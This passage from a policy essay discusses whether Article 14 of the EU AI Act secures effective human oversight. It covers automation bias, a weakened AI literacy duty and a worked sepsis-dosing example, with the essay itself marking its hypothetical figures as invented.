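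Critics doubt that the European rule will change what overseers do. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the act concentrates on the provider's duty to make people aware of automation bias and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause it. For example, a developer can warn about the bias in the manual and train every doctor, but the hospital decides how many patients each doctor covers at night. The analysis also finds the duty hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that the training took place, but not that a tired doctor remembers it on a night shift.

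The Omnibus has also weakened a related duty in the AI Act, which originally required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different objection, that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them more and so notice their failures less. The post claims that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. Saying that it doesn't acknowledge them is too strong, because Article 14 explicitly names automation bias. But nothing in Article 14 deals with reviewers becoming less careful as the system improves.

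The effect could be large enough to cancel an improvement in the policy. Suppose 2% of recommendations are unsafe and doctors stop 83% of them, as in the simulation suite. Then 34 unsafe doses reach patients per 10,000 recommendations. If the developers halve the rate of unsafe recommendations to 1%, but doctors come to trust the system and stop only half of them, 50 do. Nobody has shown that this happens with sepsis doses, and the drop to 50% is invented. But both versions could have the same override button, training and warning about automation bias.

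A legal requirement for oversight can ensure that a doctor is able to refuse a bad dose, but not that the doctor will recognise one. A strict regulator could interpret the word "effectively" in Article 14 to require evidence of how reviewers perform. But the article sets no minimum for that performance, whereas under AMLAS developers state how much risk is acceptable. A regulator could ask for the share of unsafe recommendations that the intended users stop, measured with the final screen, a realistic workload and errors subtle enough to get past the automatic blocks.
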